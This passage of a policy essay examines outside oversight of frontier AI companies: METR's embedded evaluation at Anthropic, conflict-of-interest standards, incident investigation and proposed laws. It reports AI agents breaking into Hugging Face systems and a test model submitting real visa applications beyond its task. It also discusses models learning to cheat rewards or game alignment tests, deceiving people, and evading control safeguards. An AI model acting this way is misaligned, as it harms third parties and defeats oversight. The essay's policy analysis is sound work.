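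Section 2.2 has a different gap. It covers only the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching it. Bak-Coleman's nearest real example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 would not rule Goodfire out. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

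The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets stricter conditions. It says that frontier AI companies should neither own nor govern the organisations that carry out embedded assessments, with no exception for competitors of the company being assessed. It also rules out other significant business with frontier AI companies and any payment that depends on the findings. This wording might still allow a minority shareholding like Anthropic's.

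Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The complaint about donors matters for METR because the financial links critics have traced to Anthropic run mainly through donors. Although medicine has a large literature on conflicts of interest, nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are self-citations. Requirement 2.3 makes up for some of these weaknesses, since an evaluator's own policy can be broader than the checklist, as METR's is. But the protection then depends on the policy each evaluator chooses, and METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have chosen very different ones.

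### The fear of losing access

Disclosure does little to reduce the fear of losing access, because any assessor who needs a company's permission can lose it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company embed evaluators such as METR, and cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have the government behind them, while METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

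SE Gyges also calls the comparison a malicious lie and accuses METR of complicity for failing to correct it. The post offers no direct evidence of Amodei's intentions, and METR has often been modest about its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and wrote that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR gave a similar warning in June 2026 about the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Neither statement is a reply to Amodei, but they make it hard to believe that METR meant to pass itself off as a regulator.

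METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research contain criticism that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, so the fear of exclusion has not silenced METR. But in both, METR agreed that the risk was low. A company can accept criticism of its evidence much more easily than a finding that it must stop using a model, and these reviews don't show how Anthropic would respond to such a finding. Readers also can't tell what an assessor softened before sending the company a draft.

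METR has some protection because it works with several companies and would survive losing one of them. Its new funding should also let it keep paying its staff while a company denies it access, though neither the funding nor its work with other companies would restore that access.

SE Gyges also complains that METR has too few staff. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges guesses that only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluations, whereas Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so the guess may be too pessimistic, but 25 people could not monitor a company of Anthropic's size. They can answer narrower questions, as a small team did in the acceleration study.

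### Whether a small field excuses the ties

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. There is a good deal of truth in this, since a few companies hold much of the knowledge of how to train and monitor a frontier model. The community of evaluators is small too. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the Hugging Face investigation, is now on METR's technical staff.

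The reply has not persuaded some White House officials and AI executives, who consider the existing groups too close to the top companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reported questions about the field's independence and its science. The alternatives have problems too. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems, but for paying clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. These companies have the expertise, but they also have a motive to find fault with their competitors.

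The small size of the field is also a better excuse for some ties than for others. A former OpenAI employee may know things about the company's systems that METR could hardly learn elsewhere, whereas an evaluator's marriage or job negotiations add no such knowledge. Even when someone's tie brings useful knowledge, an assessor can use it without giving that person the final word. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panellists with relevant company ties join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. METR could likewise let staff who recently worked at a company explain its systems while colleagues without such ties write the conclusions. With 25 technical staff, it should usually be able to find such colleagues.

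## What effective outside oversight would require

People who call for oversight of AI companies may want an outsider to inform the public about risk, to verify that a company keeps its commitments, or to have the power to make the company act. Suppose a company promises that software will monitor everything its internal AI agents do. An assessor might inform the public by attacking the monitor and publishing how often it misses serious misbehaviour. The assessor would verify the promise by checking that the monitor was running on every agent. Neither role would give the assessor the power to switch the agents off if the monitor failed.

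METR mainly claims the job of informing the public about "the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems", in the words of its home page. Painter's known request to the Senate, for more disclosure about models and incidents, serves the same purpose. METR also does something close to verification when it reviews a company's risk report. It claims no power to compel anyone, but it has suggested that the government prepare to use such power. In March 2025 it advised the White House to consider requiring companies to report large training runs, and to consider having outsiders oversee the safety and security plans of companies that work above a certain scale, but only "as future circumstances may warrant".

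### METR's October 2026 proposal

In October 2026 METR published a proposal for informing the public about loss-of-control risks. Painter presented the proposal as METR's version of embedded assessment. It covers three subjects, according to METR's page on its current approach.

One subject for outside assessment is alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. METR would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training is hiding evidence of worse problems, since a model may have learned to avoid only the misbehaviour that staff notice.

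To assess control, METR would ask whether a company's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. This question is useful even if nobody can tell what the agents want, because good safeguards should stop an agent whatever its aims. METR would also measure how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, as it has done at Anthropic. A reassuring finding about safeguards goes out of date sooner if the models are improving quickly.

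METR wants to be open about each project's scope, redactions and limitations. It also wants company staff to be free to share information on the agreed topics, and to publish its findings quickly. Staff who have to clear every answer with a lawyer will probably tell an assessor less, and a report that comes out six months late may describe models the company no longer uses.

The company would still control access and redactions, so it could refuse to discuss its most awkward topic. If the report stated its scope openly, careful readers could at least see that the topic was missing. But many people will hear only that METR has examined the company, and METR does not offer an assurance that the company's models are safe.

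### What an investigation of misbehaviour should answer

On July 28, 2026, METR set out what outsiders should investigate after an AI agent seriously misbehaves. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and it wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones.

According to The Decoder's account, the investigators would first establish which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

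METR then wants to know what caused the behaviour. Many companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If some of those tasks rewarded cheating, the company may have unintentionally taught the model to cheat. Investigators would look for the training runs responsible, ask whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and judge whether the company's planned fix would address the cause.

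These questions need different kinds of access. Complete transcripts and interviews with staff can establish much of what happened. Investigators have to run the model themselves and vary the situation to find out what an agent would have done in other circumstances. They need to search the training data to find out whether training encouraged the behaviour. METR suggests doing this with prompt-based classifiers, in which an AI model follows written instructions to flag similar episodes so that investigators can count them. The most thorough check METR describes is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. That could be very expensive for a frontier model, so investigators would probably have to save it for the few explanations that matter most.

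The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had the transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model. A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested a law requiring companies to submit to investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity.

Even with full access, outside investigators cannot investigate an incident that nobody has noticed. The Decoder reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the hack, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. An outside investigator who waited for OpenAI to call would have started no earlier than OpenAI itself.

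### Is it too early to verify anything?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a more ambitious role for outsiders. In the September 2026 essay that SE Gyges quotes, he wanted embedded evaluators to check that companies follow their safety practices and keep their promises. The evaluators would also report incidents and help judge the alignment of models and training processes. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any "pacing commitments" (promises to slow AI development) and compared the evaluators to bank supervisors.

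Ajeya Cotra of METR, again writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra values verification but doubts that companies' present claims are precise enough to verify. For example, a company can report that its model scored well on an alignment test, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and that if AI research suddenly accelerated, even a forecast for the next few months could become unreliable.

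Cotra therefore wants outsiders to spend their time producing evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy one another's methods and find out whether they work. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed because they gain less from going fast. Publishing the evidence would also expose a lazy or overly friendly evaluator. Cotra concedes that the Hugging Face report fell short of this ideal, since it included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

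Cotra is persuasive about claims that a model is safe, but outsiders could already check promises about what a company does. For example, Cotra mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. An evaluator with access to the training records could confirm whether they did, even without a settled measure of loss-of-control risk. The evaluator could not say how much the slowdown had improved safety, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would want to know that it had happened. Amodei's case for verification is strongest for such promises.

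The bank comparison is weaker. American bank supervisors can demand records, order a bank to change its conduct, and apply established measures, such as the capital a bank must hold against losses. They also keep most of their findings confidential, because they report to an authority that can act on them. METR has no such authority behind it and relies mainly on publication for influence, so redactions limit its influence more than confidentiality limits a bank supervisor's. Legal powers do not guarantee success either. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

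### Three ways to add legal authority

A July 2026 House bill would have the Commerce Department accredit private auditors of AI companies. Other proposals would create a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, or have a federal agency test AI models itself.

Accreditation could expand oversight faster than hiring at a government agency could, because it would draw on private firms. The accrediting department could also set rules on conflicts of interest and strike off auditors who break them, which no voluntary standard such as AEF-1 can do. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and if Cotra is right about the science, they could check whether a company followed its own procedures but not whether those procedures were good enough. Companies might then pass off compliance with their procedures as proof that the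 procedures were good enough.

An investigator can ask what happened even without a standard. The NTSB can compel companies to produce records, and it publishes a probable cause and recommendations, though it cannot order anyone to adopt them. American law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. A similar rule for AI might make companies less afraid that candour would help a plaintiff, who could still find other evidence. The NTSB lets manufacturers contribute expertise to its investigations but not write its conclusions, and an AI investigator could do the same with AI companies and groups like METR.

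The drawback is that an investigation begins after the harm is done. That would be little comfort after a catastrophe, but the Hugging Face break-in was serious without being catastrophic. Investigating such cases thoroughly could help prevent worse ones. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Amos Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also calls on the government to look beyond single events and evaluate "systemic failures" with a view to meaningful regulation.

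The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme. Developers would have to submit information about their advanced systems and could not deploy those systems until they met the programme's criteria, PYMNTS reported. Of the three approaches, only this one would routinely stop a model before it caused harm. But if "deploy" means release to customers, the ban would not cover internal deployment, where METR thinks much of the danger lies.

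The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change that definition only with a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because the threshold is so hard to change, it will probably become outdated as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

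Some proposals would give the government power to stop models without doing much to help it understand them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Officials could order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. They would need reliable information to know when to use that power, and for now much of it would come from the company whose model they might shut down.

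Courts can already order a company to stop some conduct. Liu reported that the group that sued OpenAI over the break-in wants an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if the group wins, the order would forbid one kind of harm but would not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to prevent it.

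Of the three main approaches, a federal investigator looks like the most useful first step. It could begin before anyone agrees on how to measure loss-of-control risk, and its reports would help others write the standards that auditors and testing agencies need. This is a reason to start with an investigator, but a poor reason to wait if a model seemed dangerous today.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2026, while support was growing for a bipartisan Senate bill, Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a separate bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, Semafor reported. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models, and called for a new federal agency and criminal penalties for companies. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety rules.

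The White House has preferred to let the industry police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi, adding that companies worried about their models were free to throttle them. Henry Papadatos, executive director of the nonprofit SaferAI, replied in effect that the companies' efforts were good but rested "on their goodwill". A company may slow down whenever it likes, but one that does so alone may lose business to one that doesn't.

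### What the rules require now

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits the companies that signed it to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, one of them. This pledge falls far short of giving any evaluator a legal right of access.

The administration has become firmer about incident reporting. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one online. The government processed none of the applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior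 Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices the next day. Reports to officials would help the government, but the public would learn from them only if someone published them.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. Violating the framework is illegal, yet SB 53 doesn't assign any outside party to inspect developers for compliance.

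Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept stronger requirements. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so and, in serious cases, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Of these regimes, the EU's comes closest to combining outside evaluation with the power to act on the results.

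News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

### How Anthropic's arrangement with METR measures up

**Access.** Anthropic's arrangement does well here. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but METR's experience supports the conclusion. Anthropic has promised METR roughly this kind of access, and Amodei's description includes the processes that train the models. A serious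 incident would test that promise more, because METR would want to run the model involved and search its training data. In the study of research acceleration, METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models.

METR publishes its own results and Anthropic cannot veto them, which meets most of what METR asked for in October. METR published the acceleration study within weeks of finishing it. But Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the study falls well short of Cotra's standard that readers should be able to form their own view. Anthropic may have good reasons to protect its research methods. A second group of experts with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making those methods public, but this would reassure only readers who trusted that group.

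**Staffing.** Six people can study one or two questions at a time, but they cannot also verify all of Anthropic's safety commitments, watch for incidents and examine each training process, as Amodei's description would require. METR need not do everything, because Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. But the shortage extends beyond this arrangement. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* includes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build tests fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. If every frontier company embedded a team, as Amodei proposes, they would compete for the same few experts.

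METR has no authority over Anthropic. It can publish a critical report or tell the public that it has lost access, and either might embarrass the company into changing course. But an assessor that depends on companies' cooperation may hesitate to use that influence. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the project. It contested redactions only when they passed a "relatively high bar", and in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. That project was an earlier pilot, and the terms with Anthropic are better in some respects, but METR still needs the company's permission for access. A law that guaranteed access to qualified assessors would remove much of that pressure, even if it left every decision about stopping a model to the government.
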